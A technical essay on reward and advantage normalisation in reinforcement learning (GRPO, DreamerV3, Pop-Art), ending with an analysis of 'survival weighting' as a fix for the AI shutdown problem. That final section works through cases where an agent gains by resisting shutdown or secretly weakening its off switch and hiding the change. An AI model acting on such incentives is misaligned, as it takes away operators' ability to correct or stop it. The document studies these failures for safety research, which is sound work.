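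These prompts do not get the largest updates, although the term "difficulty bias" may suggest that they do. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update is its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the difference is multiplied by the variance instead. If the difference is the same size in both groups, a group with one right answer in eight gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's bias is therefore that it reduces the updates for hard prompts less than Dr. GRPO does.

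Whether this is a fault depends on the aim of the training. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, which most benchmarks measure. GRPO gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. This is weak evidence about language models, because each simulated prompt had its own success probability to learn, whereas prompts for a real model share one network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that the division made little difference in tests on mathematics with right-or-wrong scores.

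For hard prompts, groups with no correct answer are a bigger obstacle than the weights. Bay and Yearick calculated from solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of 8 answers would be entirely correct or entirely wrong. With groups of 8, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 54% of the average update that very large groups would give. It needs groups of 69 to get 95%.

Dividing by the spread can also give wrongly marked answers large positive or negative advantages. Suppose the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker misjudges 10% of all answers. The checker then marks 10.8% of the answers as correct, but only about one in twelve of these is. If the checker accepts a single answer in a group of 8, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, although it is probably wrong. On easy prompts, even if all 8 answers are right, the checker will reject at least one of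 them in 57% of groups, and a lone rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.47.

El Mansouri and colleagues show that such errors weaken the difficulty bias, because they keep the spread of scores away from zero even on extreme prompts. In the example with a 1% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.31 instead of 0.10. They also prove that the average update still points in the right direction if the rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than 1, but that training settles at a lower accuracy than with a perfect checker. Their correction, based on estimates of the two error rates, improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. Removing the division would not solve the problem of checker errors, because mistaken and genuine successes would still get equal advantages.

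### Graded scores

The division does more damage when the scores can take any value, as they do when another language model, a *reward model*, rates each answer's quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat each score as the answer's true quality plus random noise. If the true qualities in a group have variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the program divides by about $\sqrt{v + \tau^2}$. When the answers are almost equally good, $v$ is close to zero, and the division makes the noise as large as a normal difference in quality.

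They tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real users, with 8 answers to each prompt. One version used only the reward model's score. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group; one measured difference in wording and the other in meaning. Each cell gives the result with the division, then the result without it. The win rates are percentages judged by GPT-4o, and the last column is the number of different answers the model gives when asked the same question ten times.

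| Score used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline is well within the margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. This is the clearest evidence that the division can do harm. However, removing it also changes the size of the advantages relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, so less noise may not explain all of the improvement.

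Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower bound on the noise. If $R$ is the score for a given prompt, the mean squared error of that prompt's gradient is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2.$$

They describe this as noise that grows in proportion to $1/\operatorname{Var}(R)$ as the variance of the scores falls. That description is misleading, because $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ includes the noise and equals $v + \tau^2$. The middle fraction is therefore the share of the variance that comes from noise, which can't exceed 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, this share is 1% when the standard deviation of the true qualities is 0.1, and 99% when it is 0.001. Without the division, $\tau^2$ would replace the fraction, and it equals 0.0001 in both cases. Like the example with 0.701,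 the bound shows that the division doesn't make the noise grow without limit, but does make it as large as a full learning signal on prompts where there is almost nothing to learn.

An extremely high or low score causes the opposite problem by making the denominator too large. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one score moves further from the others, the differences between the other answers' advantages shrink to zero. For example, suppose eight answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best has an advantage of 1.5 and the worst −1.5. If a scoring fault changes one of the 0.5s to 10, that answer's advantage becomes 2.47, while the best of the others gets −0.26 and the worst −0.44. Training now discourages the best of the ordinary answers about 60% as strongly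 as the worst.

### Experiments with agents and recommenders

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, FrozenLake, a walk across slippery ice, and two kinds of mathematics problem. They also tested a filter that ranks the prompts in each batch by the variance of their scores and keeps only the top ones, enough to account for 90% of the total variance. These are the highest success rates during training, in percent:

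| Task | GRPO | GRPO with filter | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| FrozenLake | 70.9 | 67.9 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Countdown | 95.7 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 97.9 |

Without the filter, the two methods performed about equally on three tasks, and Dr. GRPO did far worse on FrozenLake. The overall size of the advantages is a likelier reason for this gap than a bias between prompts. In a group of 16, the division makes the advantages two to four times larger, so without it the fixed penalty terms in the objective have more influence. A bias between prompts probably can't explain such a large gap, because FrozenLake has right-or-wrong scores. Dr. GRPO also handles answer length differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

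On Sokoban, the filter nearly doubled GRPO's success rate and did nothing for Dr. GRPO, which fits the idea that GRPO gives too much weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary. But the filter also raised PPO's success rate on this task from 12.9% to 28.9%, and PPO does not divide by a group's spread. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation that also applies to PPO. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model affects every prompt equally, as does the bonus many programs add for varied answers. On prompts whose scores hardly vary, these terms outweigh what the model learns from the scores. The model then drifts towards stock reasoning that has little to do with the particular prompt, which Wang and colleagues call *template collapse*.

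To check this, they sorted prompts into six classes by the variance of their scores and measured the gradients. The part of the gradient that came from the scores grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed the same. Even in the class with the lowest variance, the scores produced a substantial gradient, but it carried almost no useful information.

High variance can also reflect chance rather than useful information. On FrozenLake, the agent can slip at random, so identical plans can get different scores. When Wang and colleagues increased this randomness, the filter kept its advantage up to 50% but lost it at 80% to 100%.

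In their recommender study, Li, Jiang and colleagues tested the division more directly, by comparing it with dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The training data were film requests on Reddit, each with replies from about five people on average. The model wrote eight lists of 20 titles per request, and the program normalised the scores separately for each position in the list. A title could be scored in one of three ways: 1 if a randomly chosen replier had suggested it, 1 if any replier had, or the share of repliers who had.

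The last of these should be vulnerable to the division. Suppose 40 people replied, and one list contains a title that one person suggested, while the other seven have no hit at that position. The scores are 0.025 and seven zeros, so the title gets an advantage of 2.47. It would get the same advantage if all 40 people had suggested it, so one vote can count 40 times as much as it should.

In practice, the division did no harm. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter model, as the percentage of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's list:

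| Title scores | Divided by the group's spread | Divided by the batch's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if a random person suggested it | 21.1 | 20.9 |
| Share of people who suggested it | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| 1 if anyone suggested it | 22.5 | 21.8 |

Dividing by the group's spread was slightly better for every kind of score, including the one expected to suffer. The differences were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the margins of error for comparisons in this test are about half a point. With larger models, the choice of spread made no difference for the last kind of score. One run went badly wrong when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the shares moved extremely far from its starting point after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. The division may not have been the cause, because that run had no control on the length of the lists, and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model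 that had one trained normally. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that their 40-fold example is a worst case rather than a typical result.

### What the repairs change

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so training simply maximises the average score. This avoids magnifying trivial differences between scores, but it gives prompts scored on a larger scale more influence on training. Leaving out the division therefore works best when all prompts use the same scale.

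Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise. All prompts share one denominator, so their relative weights are the same as without the division, and the program still adapts to the general level of the scores. The table compares the three methods, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 for the batch:

| Method | Advantage of 0.701 among seven scores of 0.700 | Advantage of one right answer among seven wrong ones |
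|---|---|---|
| Division by the group's spread | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| No division | 0.0009 | 0.875 |
| Division by the batch's spread | 0.002 | 2.19 |

The batch-wide version protects less against extreme advantages, because the limit on their size now depends on the size of the batch. If only one of 1,024 answers is correct, the standard deviation of the batch is about 0.03, and the correct answer's advantage is 28. Scores this uniform are unlikely in a batch of mixed difficulty, but they could occur early in training on very hard problems or late in training on easy ones.

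DAPO keeps GRPO's division but discards every group in which all answers have the same score, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This *dynamic sampling* doesn't change the relative weights of the prompts. The discarded groups had advantages of zero, so replacing them only increases the number of useful groups per batch. In the recommender study, this method brought little improvement and made each step take three times as long.

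Dynamic sampling also fails to remove groups with trivial differences, such as seven scores of 0.700 and one of 0.701, because it drops only uniform groups. The variance filter in *RAGEN-2* would usually remove such a group, but it changes the objective by ignoring prompts whose answers are about equally good and favouring those whose scores depend heavily on luck.

Another approach is to create differences in uniform groups. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. In one method, they asked the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them into each group of eight. The six right answers then get advantages of about 0.6 and the two wrong ones about −1.7. In the other method, they only added two or three zeros to the list of scores before calculating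 the mean and the standard deviation. With two zeros, every right answer gets an advantage of about 0.5. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.5 | 41.2 |

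The added zeros helped the smaller model a little and made the larger one worse than plain GRPO. This is not surprising, since a shared advantage averages out when the answers come from the current policy. The deliberately wrong answers contain information about what to avoid, and they helped both models. They also change the objective, because the model learns to avoid mistakes it made on request and might never have made otherwise. DeepSeek discards unlikely wrong answers for fear that they will mislead the model, but they were useful in this test.

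Robust scales deal with extreme scores. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, is not enough. If the denominator stays small, the extreme answer's advantage grows without limit, and if the denominator grows with the extreme score, the differences between the other answers disappear. They therefore also limit each score's distance $u$ from the centre, by replacing it with

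$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

This hardly changes small distances and keeps large ones from exceeding $\kappa$. In the example with the faulty score of 10, taking $\kappa = 1$ and a centre of 0.5 gives the best and worst of the other answers advantages of about 0.73 and −0.73, instead of −0.26 and −0.44. However, an outstanding answer also counts for less, so training no longer maximises the average score. The paper reports improvements over GSPO on mathematics, summaries and tool use. The method doesn't help with trivial differences unless its denominator also has a substantial floor, because limiting large distances has no effect on a gap of 0.001.

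### Scores that depend on the rest of the group

All these methods still subtract the group's mean. This is harmless if each answer's score depends only on that answer, but some newer rewards also depend on the other answers in the group. For example, two of the scores that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested give an answer extra credit for being different from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such rewards, subtracting the mean changes what the model learns.

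The simplest case is a group of two answers. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8, and each gets a bonus if they differ. The bonus is the same for both, so it cancels when the program subtracts the mean. Both advantages are zero whether the model gave two different good answers or the same one twice, and dividing by the standard deviation can't restore the bonus.

In larger groups, the bonus cancels only in part. An unusual answer raises the scores of the other answers too, since they now differ from it, and this raises the mean that the program subtracts from the unusual answer's own score. The expected update is

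$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

up to a constant factor, where $\text{own}(y)$ is the expected score of answer $y$ and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the expected total score of the other answers in its group. To maximise the group's average score, the second term would need a weight of $+1$. GRPO gives it a negative weight, so it rewards an answer for lowering the scores of the others. A bonus for differences between pairs of answers keeps only a third of its proper weight in groups of 4 and three sevenths in groups of 8, and it never reaches half.

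Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer like a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the distribution of real opinions there. The squared error was 0.197 before training. GRPO with groups of two answers and no division raised it to 0.491, because the model almost always gave the majority's answer. With the division, the error was 0.508. With groups of four, the errors were 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it.

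Their alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for its effect on the whole group:

$$A_i = G\,\bigl(\text{mean score of the group} - \text{mean score of the group without answer } i\bigr)$$

The program recalculates the other answers' scores as if answer $i$ were not in the group. In a group of two, this would leave only one answer and nothing to compare it with, so the method estimates the second term from other data. Team-GRPO reduced the error on the survey questions to 0.081 with groups of two and 0.074 with groups of four.

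Tripling a simple bonus for different answers corrects the average update in groups of 4, but no increase works in groups of 2. No increase can fully correct a score that multiplies quality by diversity either, like the ones that Li, Zhang and colleagues used. When Gao and colleagues trained their model with a score of this kind in groups of 8, the number of different answers out of ten fell from 4.33 to 3.51 under GRPO and rose to 4.55 under Team-GRPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues had found a small increase, from 5.28 to 5.49, with such a score and no division, but they used another model and another measure of difference.

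For groups of four or more answers, the variance of Team-GRPO's updates is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of updates from ordinary mean subtraction. Using more prompts per batch reduces this variance but not GRPO's bias.

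## A floor on the scale when rewards are rare

GRPO's small constant does little more than prevent division by zero. DreamerV3, an agent for games and simulated robots, has a floor of 1 on its denominator, so in some tasks it divides by 1 and leaves returns unchanged. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. The highest possible score is 10 in one Atari game and 89 million in another, so DreamerV3 has to rescale returns without knowing their size in advance.

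DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks. The *world model* predicts what will happen after an action, the *critic* predicts the return, and the *actor* is the policy. The actor learns from sequences of about 15 steps imagined by the world model, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends. Because these returns are predicted, they are mostly prediction errors until the agent finds its first reward.

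### The rule

For an imagined return $R$ and the critic's prediction $v$, the learning signal is

$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1, S)}, \qquad S = \text{moving average of } \bigl(P_{95}(R) - P_{5}(R)\bigr).$$

Here $P_{95}$ and $P_5$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in a batch. The actor also gets an exploration bonus of $\eta = 0.0003$ times its entropy, which rewards it for spreading its choices over many actions.

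Hafner and colleagues use percentiles because a few easy episodes in a random environment can bring unusually high returns. Suppose 98 returns lie evenly between 0 and 10 and two are 1,000. Dividing by the full range of 1,000 would reduce the differences between the ordinary returns to 0.01 or less. The gap between the percentiles is only about 9, so the outliers barely affect the scale. However, they still exceed 100 after the division and remain in the update. DreamerV3 limits the resulting damage by capping the gradient.

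The moving average keeps $S$ from jumping suddenly, since each new batch contributes only 1% to it. If the gap rises from 1 to 100, $S$ is 1.99 after one batch and reaches about 50 after 69 batches. A single odd batch therefore has little effect, but when the agent discovers a much richer source of reward, the new returns are still far too large after scaling for the first few dozen updates.

### Noise before the first reward

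Suppose the agent has not found any reward yet, and its predicted returns vary by about 0.01. Without the floor, the program divides them by 0.01, so the noise grows to about 1 and competes with the exploration bonus. With the floor, it divides them by 1 and the noise stays at about 0.01.

The size of the returns relative to the bonus matters more than the size of the update. DreamerV3's optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, divides each gradient by its recent size, so multiplying the whole objective by 100 would change little. But the optimiser cannot restore the balance between the returns and the bonus. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes a similar scaling effect in Atari agents, where the common optimiser Adam seemed to cancel many differences in scale.

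For a single decision, the best policy under the combined objective is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{A(a)}{\eta\,\max(1, S)}\right),$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. Most of the noise averages out over many samples, but a network may also consistently overrate one action. Suppose this lasting error is 1% of the scatter, or 0.0001, and there are two actions. With the floor, the exponents differ by $0.0001/0.0003$, or a third, and the policy picks the overrated action 58% of the time. Without the floor, they differ by 33, so the agent practically always picks it and stops exploring. The floor has its limits, because a lasting error of 0.01 would have the same effect even with the floor.

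The floor is still needed after the first rewards arrive. If 1% of the returns are 1 and the rest are close to zero, both percentiles fall among the near-zero returns, and the gap between them stays at about 0.01. Without the floor, the program would scale the reward up to 100. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale it only to about 10, because the standard deviation takes the rare reward into account and would be about 0.1. Scaling by percentiles therefore depends on a floor even more than scaling by the standard deviation does.

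### What the floor costs

A floor of 1 is suitable only if returns much smaller than 1 are unimportant. If a task's true returns are all below 1, the program does not scale them up, so the exploration bonus has too much influence.

For example, suppose an agent is 100 steps from a single reward, and one of two actions gets it there a step sooner. DreamerV3 multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so the slower action costs about 0.22% of the reward. If $S$ equals the size of the reward, the formula above gives these results:

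| Reward | Chance of the faster action with the floor | Chance without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 99.9% |

These figures exclude the 1% of choices that DreamerV3 always makes at random. With a reward of 0.01, the agent wastes almost as many steps as it saves. It would still avoid an action that permanently lost the reward, because the loss would be 0.0074, about 25 times $\eta$.

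Hafner and colleagues write that arbitrary scaling of the rewards should not influence how much an agent explores. Their rule achieves this only for returns above 1. A user who knows that a task has small rewards can scale them up, but then the settings are no longer the same for every task. In Minecraft, the agent got a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and only 0.01 for each heart of health it regained. The floor suits these rewards well because, without it, the hearts alone could have set the scale before the agent found its first item.

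The floor may do little harm on standard benchmarks. On BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests, DreamerV3 improved on earlier agents most clearly in the tests of robustness to reward scale.

### Tests of the rule

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the floor most directly in the first preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. They replaced the floor with a tiny constant and concluded from the learning curves that the floor is "critical". Dividing by the percentile gap also worked better on tasks with rare rewards than dividing by the standard deviation of the returns or of the advantages, although the standard deviation of the returns was good enough in environments without randomness.

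Another version adjusted the bonus instead of the returns. It changed $\eta$ by 10% whenever the policy's randomness moved too far from a target of 40%. This worked reliably across tasks, but it made the agent explore slowly when rewards were rare and kept it from top scores where speed or precision mattered.

In the 2025 paper, Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Return normalisation had the second-largest effect, after two changes to the world model's training objective. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others. They labelled this comparison "advantage normalization", so they apparently tested the whole rule against the older method, not the floor alone.

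All ten DreamerV3 runs in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the PPO runs did. In a later version of the preprint, Hafner and colleagues report an average return of 9.1 for DreamerV3 and 5.1 for PPO, which normalised both its rewards and its advantages. This is weak evidence about the floor, because PPO also differed from DreamerV3 in having no world model.

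In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added the rule to PPO and tested it on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. On Atari, the rule helped slightly with the original rewards and hurt slightly with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. They also had to slow the moving average, because a faster one could make returns on the control tasks fall steadily to zero.

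We can learn little about the floor from this result, because Sullivan and colleagues kept PPO's own advantage normalisation, which worked best in combination with the new rule. The floor can't keep the noise small whether the normalisation comes before or after the rule. If it comes after, it cancels whatever number the rule divided by, and if it comes before, the noise already has a size of 1 when it reaches the floor.

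Later agents have kept the method or parts of it. According to Hafner and colleagues, TD-MPC2, another agent with a world model, uses percentile normalisation. The program for *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can give imagined targets a weight of zero, and in two of its modes it leaves these targets out when it calculates the scale. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents the successor Dreamer 4, describes dividing every loss term by a running estimate of its root mean square. This balances the many outputs of one large network, but it also scales a term back up after training has made it small.

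### Running standard deviations and Pop-Art

Many older PPO programs divide each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. When rewards are rare, this standard deviation is close to zero. Suppose a first reward of 1 arrives after 10,000 steps without any. If the program updates the standard deviation before dividing, it divides by 0.01, and the reward counts as 100. The discounted sum then stays high for a few hundred steps, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.12 with DreamerV3's discount factor. A second reward of 1 would now count as about 8. The PPO program that Hafner and colleagues used for comparison capped scaled rewards at 10, so the first reward would have counted as 10.

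This method seems to help mainly by making rewards smaller and so easier for the value network to predict. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that dividing the rewards improved a basic policy-gradient method when the value network got 1 or 10 updates per batch, but had no significant effect with 100 updates. With enough training, the network can predict large rewards too, so shrinking them matters little.

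Pop-Art also scales the value network's targets, and it solves a problem that a plain running average creates. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so its prediction is 0.5. If a large reward moves the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 20, the same output would now stand for a return of 20. Every prediction would change, including those that were correct. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore change the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ of the last layer at the same time:

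$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the example, the output becomes −0.475, which still stands for 0.5, since $-0.475 \times 20 + 10 = 0.5$.

Dividing by a small $\sigma$ enlarges noise in the targets, and a very low floor does not prevent this. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the variance, but only to avoid numerical problems. The Pop-Art agent in *Return-based Scaling* kept $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 1,000, so noise of 0.01 would still have been scaled up to about 1.

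DreamerV3's critic avoids the division by passing its targets through the symlog function, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. In the 2023 preprint, this worked better than dividing rewards by a running standard deviation. The actor cannot do the same, because maximizing compressed returns would change which policy is best. A 10% chance of a return of 200 is worth more on average than a certain return of 10, but after compression the averages are 0.53 and 2.4.

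### Normalising advantages in each batch

PPO programs also commonly subtract the mean advantage of a batch and divide by the standard deviation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* listed this in 2020 among the usual implementation choices. GRPO applies the same operation to a group. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the mean and standard deviation can be noisy when calculated on small parts of a batch.

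When the agent has found no reward, all the advantages in the batch are noise, and the division gives this noise a standard deviation of 1. Hafner and colleagues object that this division puts the same emphasis on returns whether or not the agent can reach any reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the same fault in a method that trains language models by comparing randomly altered copies. If most scores are zero, one or two lucky copies determine the standard deviation. The paper suggests a limit on the standard deviation, much like DreamerV3's floor.

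The spread can also approach zero at the end of training, when the agent has little left to learn. *Muesli* (2021) describes an agent that divides by a moving average of the spread. The paper points out that normalised advantages do not shrink even when the policy is nearly optimal, and addresses this by reducing the learning rate over time.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested advantage normalisation on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should reach a success rate of nearly 100%. The advantages stayed small without normalisation but grew during training with it, although the model had less and less to learn. Both versions reached similar training scores, but the one without normalisation did better on AIME 2025, a competition not used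 in training. Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the mean. If the average advantage in a batch is 0.2, subtracting it makes an advantage of 0.1 negative, so training discourages that answer even though it was better than expected.

The rewards in this experiment were 0 or 1, so the returns could never differ by more than 1. DreamerV3's rule would have divided by 1 throughout, which is the same as not dividing.

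Advantage normalisation is not always harmful. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a language model to reason, compares normalising over part of a batch, normalising over each group and not normalising at all. The developers chose the first, but test scores and growth in answer length did not differ significantly between the three. This may be because the problems still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, which would have kept the spread of rewards well above zero.

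A fixed floor also does not correct a scale that is out of date. *K-Score* (2026) criticises running means and standard deviations because the distribution of rewards changes as the policy learns. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

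## Dividing an agent's utility by its chance of survival

Survival weighting divides an agent's utility by its chance of not being shut down. It is meant to solve the *shutdown problem*, which is the challenge of building capable agents that do not resist when people want to switch them off.

An agent with almost any goal can benefit from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is 50%. Its expected utility is 5. Disabling the off switch would raise this to 10, so the agent would give up any amount of utility below 5 to do it.

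The philosopher Elliott Thornley posted a paper on this problem online, and a reader suggested a simple remedy in a comment. If a decision maker will shut the agent down with probability $p$, the agent's utility $U$ should become $U/(1-p)$. The agent collects this only if it survives, so its expected utility is

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{U}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = U,$$

whatever $p$ is. In the example, the agent would get 20 for surviving a 50% risk and 10 for running with no risk, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. The reader thought the idea would extend easily to many periods, and added that $p$ may come arbitrarily close to 1 but must never reach it.

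The formula relies on the agent valuing shutdown at zero. If the agent valued it at −1, its expected utility would be $U - p$, and it would still gain by lowering $p$.

Thornley replied that the idea seemed promising. He compared it to Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, which adds a correcting term rather than multiplying by a correcting factor as survival weighting does, and suggested checking it against that proposal's known problems. He also worried that nobody yet knows how to specify an agent's utility function precisely enough to build in such a correction.

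### When survival is unlikely

Neither the reader nor Thornley tested the idea with numerical examples, and there seems to be no published experiment with an agent trained this way. The idea's failures are therefore known only from arithmetic, although some resemble failures that researchers have measured elsewhere.

One problem is the sampling noise that comes with any rare reward. If the survival probability is 0.001, the reward from each surviving episode is multiplied by 1,000, and a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no survivor 37% of the time. A small risk at every step has the same effect in long episodes. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, only 0.66% of episodes reach step 500, so a reward there is multiplied by 152. At step 1,000, the multiplier is about 23,000. Discounting offsets this only if it shrinks rewards at least as fast as the number of survivors falls. With DreamerV3's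 discount factor of 0.997, a reward at step 500 would count 34 times as much as the same reward at the start.

YouTube's test of two caps showed that large weights can do harm in a deployed system, so they would probably do harm here too. But sampling noise is a problem only for training. An agent that calculated its expected utility exactly, from known probabilities, would avoid the noise but not the other failures.

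Suppose an agent has survived a shutdown that was 99.9% likely and must now choose between two plans with utilities of 0.50 and 0.52. Dividing by its 0.001 chance of survival gives 500 and 520, which leaves the ranking unchanged, as it always does if everything the agent cares about is scaled by the same factor. But designers often add other terms, such as a penalty for unsafe actions. If the better plan carries an unscaled penalty of 10, an ordinary agent rejects it because the plan gains only 0.02 in utility. The surviving agent accepts the penalty because its scaled gain is 20.

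Scaling the penalty by the same factor fixes this example, but the designers would also have to scale every other term, including exploration bonuses and penalties for moving away from a reference model. Any term they miss has the least influence just after the agent has survived a determined attempt to shut it down.

The weighting also removes the incentive to resist only if the denominator is the agent's true chance of survival. Suppose the program divides by 0.01, and the agent raises its real chance from 1% to 2%. Its expected utility goes from $0.01 \times U/0.01 = U$ to $0.02 \times U/0.01 = 2U$. Without any weighting, the same change would have been worth only $0.01U$, so the incentive that the division was meant to remove is now 100 times as strong. This could happen if the operators set $p$ in advance and the agent then secretly weakened the switch. The program would have to detect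 the change to correct the denominator, and the agent would gain by hiding it. (A denominator that follows the agent's choice avoids this problem but creates others.)

Capping the weights brings the incentive back in another way. With a cap of 20, the agent's expected utility is $U$ if its chance of survival is at least 1 in 20, and falls in proportion to that chance below it. The table gives the expected utility as a multiple of $U$, with the true survival chance as the denominator except where stated:

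| Real chance of survival | No weighting | Exact weighting | Denominator fixed at 0.01 | Weights capped at 20 | Weights above 20 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

When its chance of survival is below 5%, the capped agent gains $0.2U$ from each extra percentage point, 20 times as much as it would without weighting. With a mask, it gains nothing until its chance reaches 5%, and then it gains all of $U$ at once. Either way, the agent has a strong motive to resist when its operators are most determined to shut it down. A floor of 0.05 on the denominator has the same effect as the cap. Adding 0.05 to the denominator leaves the agent some incentive to raise its chance of survival at every level, but the incentive is weak when survival is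 likely. For example, going from a 50% chance to certain survival raises its expected utility from $0.91U$ to $0.95U$.

Operators who want to be certain of shutting the agent down cannot set the shutdown probability $p$ to 1, because the factor $1/(1-p)$ would be 1/0. If they leave the agent a one-in-a-million chance of survival, the factor is a million. If $p$ did reach 1, the agent could never collect anything, so its expected utility would drop from $U$ to 0. The agent would therefore give up almost $U$ to keep even a tiny chance of survival.

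### Leaving the probabilities out

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the chance of survival from the agent's calculation instead of dividing by it. The paper suggests training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens before shutdown. Preferences here are defined purely by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A POST agent reliably picks the better of two trajectories of the same length, and picks at random between trajectories of different lengths.

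Outside simple test environments, an agent can rarely choose its trajectory length outright. It can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions that he mostly expects of any competent agent, leads to a rule called *Neutrality+*. The ordinary expected utility of an option $X$ is

$$\sum_l \Pr(l \mid X)\,u_l(X),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the option's expected utility given that the trajectory has length $l$. An agent with Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities and maximizes

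$$\sum_l u_l(X).$$

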